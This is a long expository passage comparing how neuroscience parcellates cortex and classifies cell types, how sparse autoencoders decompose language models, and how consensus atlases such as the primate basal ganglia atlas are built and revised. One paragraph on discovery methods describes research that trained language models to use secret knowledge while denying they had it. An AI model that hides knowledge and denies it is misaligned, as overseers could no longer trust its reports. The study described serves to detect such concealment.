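This meets Lashley and Clark's condition, because anyone can read the criterion and repeat the calculation, but the result still depends partly on the observer. *Cytoarchitecture, probability maps, and functions* describes tracing the upper and lower edges of each profile by hand. For *Receptor architecture shapes the regional organization of the macaque cingulate cortex*, researchers first looked for areas that earlier anatomists had described and then tested the borders.

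The method also assumes that layering changes abruptly between areas, but a gradient can produce significant differences too. Suppose one of the ten numbers rises by 0.1 standard deviations from each profile to the next, with no border anywhere. The averages of any two neighbouring blocks of 16 profiles then differ by 1.6 standard deviations, or about four standard errors. A significant difference is therefore no evidence of a border. A peak in the difference is better evidence, provided it stays in the same place when the researcher changes the block size or moves to the next section.

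Brodmann and his critics were each partly right. *Pioneers of modern brain research* puts the likely number of human areas at about 200, compared with Brodmann's 43, and gives area 19 as an example of a Brodmann area that is not a meaningful functional unit. In monkeys, Brodmann's area 19 included MT, a visual area that anatomists now recognise by its connections, myelin, visual field map and neuronal responses. Bailey and von Bonin were right that a stain for cell bodies shows little at many borders, but that does not mean the borders are missing.

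### What makes a cell type hold together

Biologists learn a great deal about human muscle cells by studying muscle cells in mice. Slater (2013), in *Cell Types as Natural Kinds*, takes this success as a reason to ask what a cell type is. The traditional answer is that members of a type share an essence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines as the properties necessary and sufficient for membership. For example, an atom is gold if it has 79 protons, and this number explains much of its chemistry.

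Slater argues that cell types have no essences. An essence would have to be internal to the cell, belong to every member and to nothing else, and explain the members' other shared properties. The definitions that biologists have proposed fail these tests. His alternative draws on Richard Boyd's theory of homeostatic property clusters, in which members of a kind share most of a set of properties, no single property is required, and some mechanism makes the properties occur together. A Pvalb neuron that fires slowly can still be a Pvalb neuron if it has enough of the other properties.

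Species are a natural but limited comparison for cell types. Many biologists regard a species as a single historical lineage, with organisms as its parts, much as organs are parts of a body. Slater points out that cells of one type lack this kind of connection in space and time. Species also differ in their genomes, whereas the cell types of one animal share a genome, so something other than differences in DNA must keep a cell type's properties together.

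Gene regulation is the leading candidate. In 2016, Detlev Arendt and colleagues proposed defining a cell type as a set of cells that evolve together and partly independently of other cells. They attribute this independence to a "core regulatory complex", a group of transcription factors that jointly switch on the type's characteristic genes. A mutation that alters one type's complex can change that type without changing the others. Hongkui Zeng's 2022 review of cell types combines evolution with development, during which regulatory genes direct immature cells towards their adult identities.

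Regulation can also supply the separate states that the realist argument needs. Let x be the amount of a transcription factor that boosts its own production:

dx/dt = 2.5x² / (1 + x²) − x

The first term is production and the second is breakdown. They balance at three levels, 0, 0.5 and 2, but the middle one is unstable. A cell that starts at 0.4 falls to 0, while one that starts at 0.6 rises to 2. A population that starts evenly spread between 0 and 1 therefore ends as two groups with nothing between them. Real cells are noisy and have many interacting factors, so one would have to check whether a given pair of types has such a switch.

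The two kinds of history can give different classifications. Cells that descend from different precursors in an embryo can end up with the same regulators, and closely related cells can end up with different ones. Evolutionary definitions are also hard to use, because clustering the cells of one mouse can't show which cells evolve together. *Cell types as species* quotes the philosopher David Hull's observation that the more theoretically significant a species concept is, the harder it is to apply. The upper levels of Yao and colleagues' mouse taxonomy are closer to the regulatory definitions, because they are based on transcription factors.

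Slater no longer thinks that a kind needs an underlying cause. In his account of stable property clusters, it is enough that having some of the properties makes the rest likely, and that this connection survives changes in circumstances. *Stable Property Clusters and Their Grounds* (2022) objects, using two cases from academic medicine, that causes or other grounds explain how scientists use their categories. Cell types give some support to this objection. Cells damaged during preparation can also form a stable cluster, and to tell it from a real type, a researcher has to find out that the procedure caused it rather than something in the living brain.

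Another option is to let cells belong to a type by degrees. *Cell types as species* describes a fuzzy-set view in which each cell has some probability of belonging to each of several archetypes. This handles cells near a border well, but researchers still have to show that the archetypes are more than convenient points on a gradient.

Lubiana and Nakaya, in *Towards a pragmatic definition of cell type*, require much less of a cell type. It can be any class of cells that is explicitly defined, identifiable within some group of organisms, and useful in theory. They distinguish types within one species, types that span several species, types below the species level, and "technotypes", which belong to a particular experiment. A cluster that exists only at one setting of one algorithm would be a technotype.

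This definition would make published data easier to combine, because researchers would have to say what they mean by a name. But it provides no way to choose between two explicit definitions that are both useful, and it is not meant to identify real divisions. It suits a field in which the concept of cell type is, in the biologist Allon Klein's words, "poorly defined and incredibly useful".

### Joints in a neural network

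In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) describe three steps for reverse engineering a network: divide it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposals. If a test fails, either the proposal or the division could be wrong. They ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", an image that goes back to Plato. The divisions that engineers designed do not seem to be the joints. Individual neurons are often polysemantic, and so are attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Whole layers seem too coarse, and some representations may extend across several of them.

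Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, object to the idea that a network has one natural decomposition, whatever a researcher wants to explain. Anyone who assumes this will see feature splitting as a failure, since dictionaries of different sizes cannot all be the true one. In biology, they point out, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. A neuron's firing is a simple step in an explanation of a circuit, but it can also be explained by ion channels opening and closing, and neither level is more real than the other. Williams and colleagues would therefore judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

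The criticism applies better to the phrase "the true, disentangled features", which Williams and colleagues quote from the 2024 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Sharkey and colleagues are perhaps not the best target, since they already mention a purpose when they ask how to carve a network "for the purposes of interpretability".

The appeal to levels works for some of the differences between small and large dictionaries. When one latent for base64 text became three that together covered the same cases, both descriptions could be correct, just as descriptions of a neuron and of its ion channels can both be correct. The appeal doesn't work for absorption, because a latent for words that start with S that stays off for "short" is a faulty detector of those words at any level of description.

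Differences between seeds are a harder test for pluralism. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed have the same size, training text and intended use, so neither a different level of description nor a different purpose can justify their disagreement. Other explanations might justify it, and they have different consequences.

The dictionaries could be equivalent, with unmatched latents that cover the same subspace in different directions, as Gerasimov and colleagues' results for GPT-2 suggest. If so, the unmatched latents of both SAEs should work equally well for every task. One could call this pluralism about coordinates rather than types, and a researcher who accepts it should stop treating a single unmatched latent as a part of the network.

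Both dictionaries could also be incomplete, because each SAE was too small to learn all the real features and learned a different subset. Applying the stitching test of Leask and colleagues to SAEs of equal size could show whether the unmatched latents are novel. If they are, realism remains tenable, and the remedy is a larger or combined dictionary.

A third possibility is that training reached a poor solution, as it did for standard SAEs in Choi and colleagues' harder artificial settings, and at least one dictionary is wrong. A method that recovers the true features in such artificial data and also gives consistent results on real networks would be evidence for this explanation.

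Each of the three explanations can be true of different latents in the same SAE. Williams and colleagues think philosophy is valuable partly because it separates real obstacles from artefacts of an explanatory scheme. Differences between seeds need the same sorting, because some are errors, and calling them all legitimate alternatives would hide those errors.

They also distinguish a representation's content, which is what it is about, from its vehicle, which is the part of the system that carries that content. This helps clarify what a realist about features is committed to. Two SAEs could both indicate that Pythia represents country names in legal citations but identify different directions as the vehicle. Realism about the content would then be justified, at least if the network uses the information, but realism about either direction as the vehicle would need further evidence.

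### Different answers at different levels

One can be a realist about some divisions in a taxonomy and a conventionalist about others. The broad division between excitatory and inhibitory neurons replicates across laboratories and matches differences in how the cells act on their targets, so realism about it is hard to avoid. Many fine clusters within the inhibitory families have much weaker support from the cells' firing and shape. In other cases, the case for realism is stronger for the fine divisions than for the broad ones. Retinal types with regular mosaics are good candidates for real divisions, but grouping them into families may still be a matter of convenience.

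The most direct way to test whether the border between two neighbouring transcriptomic types is real would be to change the cells' regulators in small steps. If gene expression, firing and shape all switch from one type's to the other's at the same point, the division is real. If all three change gradually, the cells lie on a gradient and the border is a convention. If each jumps at a different point, pluralism is right about these cells. Such experiments are difficult in living brains, so researchers will often have to rely on dense sampling of the cells in between.

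In the cortex, the border between V1 and its neighbour V2 already passes a strict test, since the expression of individual genes changes abruptly there. Testing the frontal areas that Bailey and von Bonin doubted would require fine, unsmoothed measurements in individual brains to show whether the layering changes gradually or in steps. A step would be stronger evidence of a border if connections or neural responses changed at the same place. Gradual change would be evidence against a border in layering but, as MT shows, there could still be a border in another property.

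There is good reason to treat a direction in a network as a real unit if it reappears when the seed, training text and SAE design change, has similar effects on the output each time, and does not appear in the null comparisons. If only a subspace reappears, realism is justified about the subspace, and the choice of directions inside it is a convention unless the activations there form separate groups.

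## Whether one division serves every purpose

The pluralist argument assumes that different purposes favour different divisions. If one parcellation were best for every analysis, or one SAE for every task, researchers would have little practical reason to keep several. But even if the best division does change with the task, a useful division may not be real. In cells that had no types and whose gene expression was evenly spread, four clusters still explained 94% of the variance in expression.

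A division can also be real but useless for a particular task. Suppose two neighbouring cortical areas contain different cells, but the activity of each equals the same memory-related signal s plus independent noise of equal variance. Averaging the two areas halves the noise variance, so someone predicting memory can do better by ignoring the border. A model given both areas could learn to average them, but it would have to estimate the weights from limited data. If one area instead carries s and the other −s, averaging cancels the signal, so the prediction depends on keeping the areas separate.

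### Comparing parcellations on many criteria

The study in which random parcellations did surprisingly well on homogeneity also tested many other properties. Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2017), in *Human Brain Mapping*, compared 10 methods for dividing one person's cortex and 24 for dividing a group's. They used scans from the Human Connectome Project and tested the group maps on 100 people whose scans they had not used to compute their own maps. Where a method allowed it, they varied the number of parcels from 50 to 500.

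One of their measures, the silhouette coefficient, compares each location with its own parcel and with the parcels next to it:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the location's average dissimilarity from the rest of its parcel, and b is its average dissimilarity from locations in neighbouring parcels. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, s is 0.2. A negative value means the location is, on average, more similar to locations in neighbouring parcels than to the rest of its own. Arslan and colleagues left out distant parcels because they differ so much from any location that including them would raise the score of almost any map.

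On individual brains, k-means clustering had the best homogeneity and silhouette scores at every resolution, and its parcels best fitted activity during tasks. But the parcels changed a good deal between scans of the same person on different days, and they overlapped relatively poorly with Brodmann's areas. Spectral clustering, which favours parcels of similar size, was among the most reproducible methods but fitted the connectivity data worst of the methods that used it. A geometric parcellation that ignored brain activity was about as reproducible, simply because it divided the same coordinates each time.

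Anatomical atlases scored worst on homogeneity and silhouette, yet they matched or beat most other maps of similar size on overlap with Brodmann's areas. This advantage may be partly artificial, because the researchers had fitted Brodmann's map to each brain by aligning the cortical folds, which the anatomical atlases also follow. Among the group maps, the Connectome Project's 180-area map overlapped best with Brodmann's areas, but its makers had consulted earlier anatomical maps.

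No parcellation was best on every criterion, but for some purposes the choice hardly mattered. When Arslan and colleagues predicted people's sex from connections between parcels, two very different maps tied for the highest accuracy, 86%. With 100 people, the standard error of that figure is about 3.5 percentage points, and the best of many results is usually partly luck. An old anatomical atlas did about as well as maps computed from functional scans. Arslan and colleagues suggest that any available parcellation will do for simple network analyses of healthy people, but warn that this may not hold for patients or for groups with a wide range of ages.

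### How the choice of atlas affects predictions about people

Varoquaux, Dadi and Mensch (2019) point out in *What's in a Functional Brain Parcellation?* that neuroscientists use divisions of the brain to communicate, form hypotheses and analyse data. To communicate, they need names that stay the same from one study to the next, but when analysing data they can switch maps whenever another one works better.

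Dadi, Varoquaux and colleagues (2020) tested atlases with between 21 and 1,095 regions in *Fine-grain atlases of functional modes for fMRI analysis*. Finer atlases worked better for inferring what a person was doing or feeling from a map of brain activity, and the finest tended to beat analyses that used every point in the scan. But predicting a person's traits from connectivity at rest worked best with fewer regions, and the best number depended on the trait.

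| What researchers predicted | Best number of regions | Connections between them |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, drug use | about 50 | 1,225 |
| Age | about 150 | 11,175 |
| Autism, post-traumatic stress disorder, IQ | about 300 | 44,850 |

An atlas with k regions has k(k − 1)/2 connections, so 1,024 regions give more than 500,000. Dadi and colleagues had about 2,500 people across seven datasets. A finer atlas describes each person in more detail, but it also gives a model more chances to fit noise. The best number of regions therefore depends on the sample as well as the brain, and finer atlases might work better in a much larger study. The results also varied considerably between datasets, so the numbers in the table are rough.

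Dadi and colleagues built their own atlas with sparse dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs. Its regions can overlap and have graded edges, and atlases of this kind tended to perform better than hard-bordered atlases with the same number of regions. They note that training can end in different solutions, but that the resulting atlases contain similar regions and perform similarly. A dictionary can therefore be useful for all these analyses even if it is not unique.

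A smaller study found no clear pattern in which parcellation suits which trait. In *Impact of brain parcellation on prediction performance in models of cognition*, Litwińczuk, Muhlert and colleagues (2024) used five parcellations to predict age, education, sex and five cognitive abilities in 249 adults. An anatomical parcellation gave the best predictions of executive function, although they had expected parcellations based on brain function to work best for functional connectivity. The coarsest parcellation, with 93 parcels, was the only one that predicted every target better than chance with every kind of connectivity, although they had expected finer ones to do better. It was rarely the best for any particular ability, so a researcher who wants one dependable parcellation might choose differently from one who studies a single trait.

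Some of the maps that performed best may not do so again. Litwińczuk and colleagues compared the maps across 5,000 resamplings of the same people, which can make a small difference statistically significant even if it would disappear in a new sample. *Brain connectivity fingerprinting and behavioural prediction rest on distinct functional systems* reports differences between three atlases that may not replicate either. The correlations between predicted and measured intelligence were 0.26, 0.18 and 0.19, so the best atlas accounted for about 7% of the variance and the worst for about 3%, but with 318 people each correlation has a standard error of more than 0.05. All three atlases could identify individuals from their connectivity more than 90% of the time.

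Other steps in the analysis can matter more than the atlas. In *Resting‐State Hyper‐ and Hypo‐Connectivity in Early Schizophrenia*, a moderate method of removing noise gave 1,471 connections that were stronger in healthy people than in patients and none that were weaker. A stricter method gave none that were stronger and 126 that were weaker. These figures come from a 100-region atlas, but the result also nearly reversed with a much finer one. The choice of atlas and noise removal may matter less when the difference being studied is large. In *Benchmarking resting state fMRI connectivity pipelines for classification*, Medvedeva, Knyazeva and colleagues (2026) tried 256 combinations of atlas, noise removal and connectivity measure. They concluded that whether a person's eyes were open or closed could be predicted well despite substantial differences between the combinations. The best combinations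 were about 90% accurate.

### Switching cell types on and off

Cell types allow a more direct test of usefulness, because researchers can often control all the cells of a type at once. They breed mice in which cells that express a chosen gene also make an enzyme. They then inject a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein, which only cells with the enzyme can make. Depending on the protein, light makes these cells fire or silences them. If activating or silencing the cells has the same effect each time, the grouping is at least useful for predicting what such interventions will do.

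Pvalb cells, one of the broad inhibitory families, passed this test in the mouse visual cortex. In 2012, Bassam Atallah and colleagues raised and lowered the activity of these cells while mice viewed moving patterns. Nearby excitatory neurons responded less when the Pvalb cells were more active, and more when they were less active, but their preferences for particular orientations changed only modestly. Above a threshold, a neuron's new response r′ was roughly a linear function of its old response r:

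r′ = αr + β

The Pvalb cells therefore act partly as a volume control, and the Simons Foundation's *Crossing the Divide* gives this role as an example of what genetic targeting has revealed. However, another group reported in the same year that activating Pvalb cells made neighbouring neurons more selective for orientation. The groups stimulated the cells differently, which may explain the disagreement, so any claim of a "consistent effect" has to specify the strength and timing of the stimulation.

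In other cases the family is too coarse. Tasic and colleagues' taxonomy includes Sst-Chodl, a rare type within the Sst family whose fibres reach distant parts of the cortex. Jacob Ratliff and colleagues reported in 2024 that these cells are most active when mice are drowsy or asleep. Activating them produced the slow, synchronised cortical activity typical of sleep and made the mice sleep more. Someone who activated the whole Sst family would mostly activate other cells and could easily miss this effect. Yao and colleagues later gave Sst-Chodl its own subclass, so the level at which a type sits can also differ between taxonomies.

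A consistent effect does not prove that a group is a single type. Suppose 90% of the cells in a group each raise some response by 1 unit and the other 10% each lower it by 1 unit. Activating the whole group reliably raises the response, by an average of 0.8 units per cell, and a researcher would have to target the two parts separately to discover that they have opposite effects. Conversely, two real types can have the same effect on the one behaviour an experiment measures.

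Gene expression also fails to separate some groups of neurons that matter for a circuit. In 2020, Edward Callaway's laboratory sequenced two populations of neurons that respond differently to visual stimuli and send their fibres to different visual areas. The populations did not form distinguishable transcriptomic clusters, so a tool that targets such clusters could not control them separately. In the habenula, which lies deeper in the brain, however, four genes marked populations that differ in their location, the targets of their fibres and their role in a decision task. Callaway suggests that genes may specify older, deeper circuits more rigidly. He told the Simons Foundation that "you have to have different definitions for different questions".

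### Detecting and steering known concepts

A latent is useful for detection if its activity shows whether a concept is present, and for steering if changing it pushes the model's output towards the concept. Both uses have simple competitors. To compute the difference in means, for example, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept and subtracts the average activations:

w = μ₊ − μ₋

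The product w · h then serves as a detector, and adding w to the activations can steer the model. A linear probe, a classifier trained on the same labelled texts, also finds a direction for detection.

These methods have an advantage because they can use any direction, while someone using a single latent has to pick from those in the dictionary. Suppose the two kinds of text differ by two standard deviations along the best direction, with equal noise in all directions. The best detector is then right 84% of the time. A latent with a cosine similarity of 0.7 to that direction, which usually counts as a match between dictionaries, is right only 76% of the time. With very few labelled texts, the estimate of the best direction may be poor, and a good latent could do better.

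Early comparisons mostly favoured the simple methods. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published AxBench, which tests detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. The difference in means was among the best detectors, plain prompting steered best, and SAEs were not competitive at either. Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues then tested detection on 113 datasets under conditions that might favour SAEs, including scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled examples. SAEs won on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve the results. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes detected harmful requests better than SAE-based ones when the requests differed from the training examples, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

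Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov (2025) later noted that researchers usually choose latents for steering by the text that activates them, as AxBench did. They gave each latent separate scores for how well it described the input and how clearly it affected the output, and found that few latents scored highly on both. Discarding the latents with little effect on the output improved steering two- to threefold and made SAEs competitive with methods that use labels. AxBench's steering results for SAEs therefore partly reflected a poor choice of latents. This is also evidence for pluralism within a single dictionary, since the best latent for detecting a concept is often not the best one for producing it. The negative results for detecting known concepts with enough labels still stand.

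Different SAE designs also suit different tasks. Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and colleagues (2025) compared more than 200 SAEs on the eight measures of SAEBench. Newer designs such as TopK and JumpReLU reconstructed activations best for a given number of active latents, and Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse. But Matryoshka SAEs were clearly better at avoiding absorption and at separating concepts, so removing one concept did less damage to others. Their lead grew with dictionary size. Someone who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would have rejected the best design for isolating a concept. These measures were noisy in Chanin's audit, so small differences in rank mean little. The drop in absorption is easier to trust because it is large and Bussmann and colleagues also found it.

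A good score on these tasks does not show that the latents are real features, because SAEs with random, frozen directions detected concepts almost as well as trained ones in Korznikov and colleagues' tests. A poor score is equally weak evidence against a latent. Even if an SAE found the exact direction along which a network represents a concept, a probe could detect the concept better by also using related cues elsewhere in the activations.

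How much this matters depends on the goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish pragmatic interpretability, which works towards safety through measurable proxy tasks, from ambitious interpretability, which seeks a complete understanding of a network's mechanisms. A pragmatic researcher can use the probe for harmful requests, but an ambitious one needs more, because the probe doesn't show what else the network represents.

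### Looking for unknown concepts

Researchers can train a probe only for a concept they have already thought of. Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that this limit explains much of the disagreement about SAEs, since the negative results mostly concern known concepts and the more encouraging results concern discovering new ones.

Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a method that looks for properties of texts that predict some outcome, such as which party a speech in Congress came from. It trains an SAE on numerical summaries of the texts, selects the latents that best predict the outcome, and has a language model describe each one. The researchers then test these descriptions as hypotheses on texts they had set aside. On three real datasets, the method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the alternatives they tried, and needed far less computation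 than recent methods that use only language models.

Other methods sometimes work better than SAEs for discovery. Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use secret knowledge while denying that they had it, then had another model try to find the secret. SAEs helped, but writing the opening words of the trained model's answer and letting it continue usually worked better. That method suits secrets the model can put into words, but it may work less well for patterns the model has never learned to describe.

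A latent can also be useful for discovery without being reliable enough to support a claim about the network. The final test in HypotheSAEs applies the latent's description to new texts, so a hypothesis can succeed even if the latent that suggested it would not reappear with another seed. Instability could even help by giving researchers more latents to examine. If two SAEs share 42% of their latents, as in Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, together they contain about 1.58 times as many distinct latents as one alone. Some of the additional latents will be worthless, but testing on new texts can filter out bad hypotheses.

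## How consensus atlases are made and revised

Even if no division of the brain suits every purpose, researchers need to agree on something to compare their results. They can agree on a vocabulary for describing what they measure, such as "fast-spiking" for neurons that fire rapidly with little slowing. They can also agree on a reference set of units, such as a list of cell types, or on a procedure for matching new data to units already defined. Agreement on one does not bring agreement on the others. Two laboratories can both call a neuron fast-spiking but assign it to different types, and researchers can use the same matching procedure to compare data with several rival lists.

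### From shared words to a shared list

In 2005, specialists in the cortex's inhibitory neurons met in Petilla de Aragón, Spain. The terminology they published in 2008 standardised the properties a researcher should report: a neuron's shape and connections, the molecules it contains and how it fires. For instance, a neuron's response to a steady current can start with a burst, start after a delay or do neither, and its firing can then slow down, speed up or stay regular. The specialists did not agree on a list of types, but researchers can use these terms to describe a cell without deciding how many types there are.

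A later experiment suggests this caution was justified. In a study published in 2013, Javier DeFelipe and colleagues asked 42 experts to classify 320 inhibitory neurons by shape. The experts agreed fairly well on general properties, such as whether a cell's axon stayed within one layer, and on distinctive types such as chandelier cells. They agreed much less on some other traditional types, including some kinds of basket cell. A list fixed in 2005 would probably have contained names that experts could not apply consistently.

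By 2020, single-cell RNA sequencing had made a common list of cell types look more practical. It measures thousands of genes in very large numbers of cells, and laboratories can compare the results quantitatively. Rafael Yuste, Michael Hawrylycz and colleagues proposed classifying the neurons of the neocortex by gene expression first, then describing the shape, firing and connections of each resulting type. They wanted a hierarchical classification that the community would keep updating, much as geneticists update reference genomes. In the same year, Jeremy Miller and colleagues proposed a naming convention that gives each taxonomy, and each group within it, an identifier separate from its name, so researchers can rename a group without losing its link to earlier papers.

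Starting from gene expression is a convention with good practical reasons behind it. It does not settle which boundaries are real, since fine transcriptomic types in the Patch-seq studies often had no matching boundary in the neurons' firing or shape. But a community can start there and use other measurements to correct the taxonomy, which is roughly how the basal ganglia atlas was made.

### How the basal ganglia atlas reached 61 groups

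On 12 November 2026, the BRAIN Initiative Cell Atlas Network (BICAN), a consortium funded by the US National Institutes of Health, published its atlas of cell types in the primate basal ganglia. The atlas sorts 1.8 million cell nuclei from humans, macaques and marmosets into 61 consensus groups and came out in a package of 28 papers, according to The Transmitter's *New BRAIN Initiative phase spawns basal ganglia ‘parts’* (2026).

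Johansen, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, the preprint of the main study. They first clustered each species separately, after correcting for differences between donors, and kept clusters separate only if their difference in gene expression passed the threshold of 150 used for the mouse taxonomies. This produced far more clusters than there are groups in the final list. Medium spiny neurons, which make up about three-quarters of the neurons in the basal ganglia, formed 130 clusters in humans, 85 in macaques and 132 in marmosets.

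Johansen and colleagues then aligned the three species and combined the clusters into 61 groups, which nest within 36 subclasses, 12 classes and 4 neighbourhoods. The consensus is therefore coarser than the original clusters, which researchers who study one species can still use. "Consensus" here means agreement between species as well as between researchers.

The order of the levels was harder to justify from the data alone. Medium spiny neurons differ in which dopamine receptor they carry (D1 or D2) and in whether they lie in the lower part of the striatum or in one of two compartments of the upper part, called matrix and striosome. These two receptors and three locations give six of the 61 groups. When Johansen and colleagues compared groups using all the genes that the species share, those in the lower striatum separated clearly from those in the upper striatum. Using only transcription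 factors, they found that the main division was between D1 and D2. Measuring which stretches of DNA are accessible in each cell distinguished the locations but not the receptors.

The taxonomy puts the receptor at the higher level, in line with decades of work on the D1 and D2 pathways. Either order would give the same six groups, but the order determines which groups count as close relatives, and so changes any result reported for a whole subclass.

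The names also follow the literature. According to the Allen Institute's *HMBA BasalGanglia Consensus Taxonomy*, the team added information about conserved genes to established names and also recorded synonyms from earlier atlases. A specialist can work out what "STRd D1 Matrix MSN" means, whereas one related supertype in the mouse atlas is labeled "0279 STR D2 GABA_6". However, readers can bring old assumptions to familiar names. Johansen and colleagues point out that "matrix" in a group's name refers to the cells' molecular signature and typical location, not to a compartment with strict borders.

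### How strong the evidence for the groups is

Johansen and colleagues used a demanding version of MetaNeighbor to test whether the groups replicate across species. For each group, it finds the two most similar groups in another species and measures how well it can distinguish cells of the best match from cells of the second-best. They counted an AUROC above 0.7 as strong replicability.

Comparing close relatives makes this a hard test, but the team made it easier by using only conserved marker genes. They had also used MetaNeighbor to refine the cluster boundaries, and they reviewed clusters that aligned poorly across species and excluded those that failed their criteria. Some of the agreement between species therefore comes from how they built the taxonomy.

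The team also used other kinds of measurement, both to check the groups and to revise them. For example, data on cells' positions helped to divide one set of neurons into three groups where earlier human and mouse atlases had only one. Such revisions probably improved the taxonomy, but they left less independent evidence for testing it. *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* (2026), an overview of the project, reports that the taxonomy held up in a fairer test, which applied the finished labels to more than 150 other donors.

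Some groups are less certain than others. The preprint's abstract describes all 61 as conserved over 80 million years of evolution, but the paper reports that two groups from the substantia nigra had no counterpart in the earlier mouse and human atlases. Their nuclei may have come from neighbouring tissue by accident. Another group, a newly described hybrid, makes up only about 1% of medium spiny neurons and combines features of matrix and striosome cells. It is classified in the D2 subclass, but its gene expression also resembles that of a separate subclass. The larger sample made this group detectable, but more data may change its classification.

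### Comments from outside and shared names for places

Before publication, the team invited other researchers to criticise the draft atlas in what it called an annotation jamboree. Following instructions on the Allen Institute's *Consensus Basal Ganglia Cell Type Atlas* site, participants create a profile on the Cell Annotation Platform, a public website, then load the atlas and comment on its cell groups and their names. They can agree with a group, propose splitting it or merging it with another, or raise a different issue. The platform stores the comments so that the taxonomy's owners can use them in later versions.

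Separating these options is useful because proposing to split a group is different from objecting to its name. But the owners still decide what to change, and agreement from participants is weaker evidence than it may look because they see the proposed groups before they comment. In DeFelipe's experiment, the experts had to classify the same neurons themselves, so disagreements were more likely to show.

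An atlas also has to record where each cell type is found, and laboratories can disagree about where one brain structure ends and another begins. BICAN therefore developed the Harmonized Ontology of Mammalian Brain Anatomy (HOMBA), a common list of anatomical terms that gives corresponding structures the same name in different species. The consortium planned its tissue sampling around HOMBA so that samples with the same label should come from corresponding places. The Allen Institute's *Human and Mammalian Brain Atlas Release* reports 2,341 structures in HOMBA, while *Iterative co-creation of harmonized human and non-human primate cellular and structural ontologies*, by Ding, Bhandiwad and colleagues, reports 2,348, so the vocabulary is changing as well.

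As their title suggests, Ding and colleagues developed the anatomical terms and the cell types together. This keeps the two lists consistent, but a match between a cell group and an anatomical region does not always independently confirm either, because each may have influenced how the other was defined.

### From version 1.0.0 to 1.1.0

The published atlas came with a new version of the taxonomy. The Allen Institute lists version 1.0.0 under the identifier CCN20250428 and version 1.1.0 under CCN20261031, with separate files for each. Each identifier therefore refers to a fixed set of groups, even after the taxonomy is revised. Version 1.1.0 has download files for humans and macaques, but the only marmoset file listed is from version 1.0.0, so someone comparing the three species could easily mix versions.

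The identifiers show that the taxonomy changed but not how. The Institute's download page does not list the changes or the reasons for them, and refers users to the publication for details. The preprint of December 2025 and the news report of November 2026 both give 61 groups, so the total apparently stayed the same, but the groups themselves may have changed. There would still be 61 if the team had merged two groups and split another in two, or moved thousands of cells from one group to another.

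The most helpful record for a user would be a table showing where the cells in each old group went. If 900 of the 1,000 cells in an old group stayed together and 100 moved to a neighbouring group, a finding about the old group would probably still hold, unless it depended mainly on the 100 that moved. Without the table, someone with data labelled under version 1.0.0 has to relabel the cells and compare the results.

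Revisions can have non-biological causes. In August 2025, an Allen Institute update log recorded that one group was missing from the human data because a filter had removed its cells, for a reason not yet known. Another was missing from the marmoset data because someone had labeled its cells as coming from an adjacent region. Researchers could have mistaken either gap for a difference between species. The log predates version 1.1.0 by more than a year, and nothing in it links these corrections to that version.

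### Matching new cells to the atlas

Most people who use the atlas will label their cells with a program such as the Allen Institute's MapMyCells instead of clustering the cells themselves. The program compares each new cell with the reference types and assigns it a label at every level of the taxonomy. It also reports a confidence estimate, which it calculates by repeating the assignment with random subsets of the marker genes. The chance of an error grows with the number of levels. If a cell has an independent 95% chance of being assigned correctly at each of four levels, it has only an 81% chance of being assigned correctly at all four.

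The Allen Institute also evaluates how well new data can be matched to each of its taxonomies and publishes the results. It acknowledges that some clusters cannot be matched robustly, for reasons such as "cutting gradients or lacking distinct marker gene expression". Every cluster had already passed a test of how distinct its gene expression was in the original data, so passing that test does not guarantee that a cluster can be recognised reliably in other people's data.

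The earlier example of cells spread evenly along a line shows why gradients cause this problem. With random errors of up to a tenth of the line's length, 95% of cells are assigned to the correct cluster when there are two equal clusters, 85% with four, and only 55% with ten. The finer divisions create more clusters than the measurements can reliably distinguish. Accuracy in the whole-brain mouse atlas was similarly lower for clusters than for subclasses, although fine clusters can also be hard to match because they are small or have few distinctive genes.

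A label assigned with high confidence can still be wrong. If a new cell's type is missing from the atlas, the same incorrect type may be the nearest match every time the program repeats the assignment. Matching works best when the program can also leave a cell unlabelled.

### Brain networks without an agreed map

Researchers who map large-scale brain networks agree much less on a reference set. In 2019, Lucina Uddin, Thomas Yeo and Nathan Spreng proposed six networks with anatomical names, such as "medial frontoparietal" for what most people call the default mode network. The following year, the Organization for Human Brain Mapping endorsed a committee, the Workgroup for HArmonized Taxonomy of NETworks (WHATNET), to work on the problem.

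The committee surveyed researchers about the names they used and published the results in 2023. A few well-known names, such as "default mode network", dominated the answers. Agreement was strongest for the default, visual and somatomotor (touch and movement) networks, and weaker for networks associated with attention and control. For example, "salience", "cingulo-opercular" and "ventral attention" refer to overlapping sets of regions, as do "frontoparietal", "control" and "central executive".

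A list of synonyms would fix the disagreements that are only about words, but it can't settle whether the salience and cingulo-opercular networks are separate, as some researchers think. The committee also found open questions about how finely to divide the brain, how much networks differ between people and over time, and how to include structures below the cortex. It recommended minimum reporting standards instead of a definitive list of networks.

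The Network Correspondence Toolbox, which Ru Kong, Nathan Spreng and colleagues published in 2025, applies this approach. A researcher supplies a new brain map, and the software computes its Dice overlap with the networks in many existing atlases, along with p-values from spin tests, but does not choose among the atlases. The researcher can then report how strongly a task's activation overlaps with the salience network in one atlas and with differently named networks in others, instead of writing that the task activated "the salience network".

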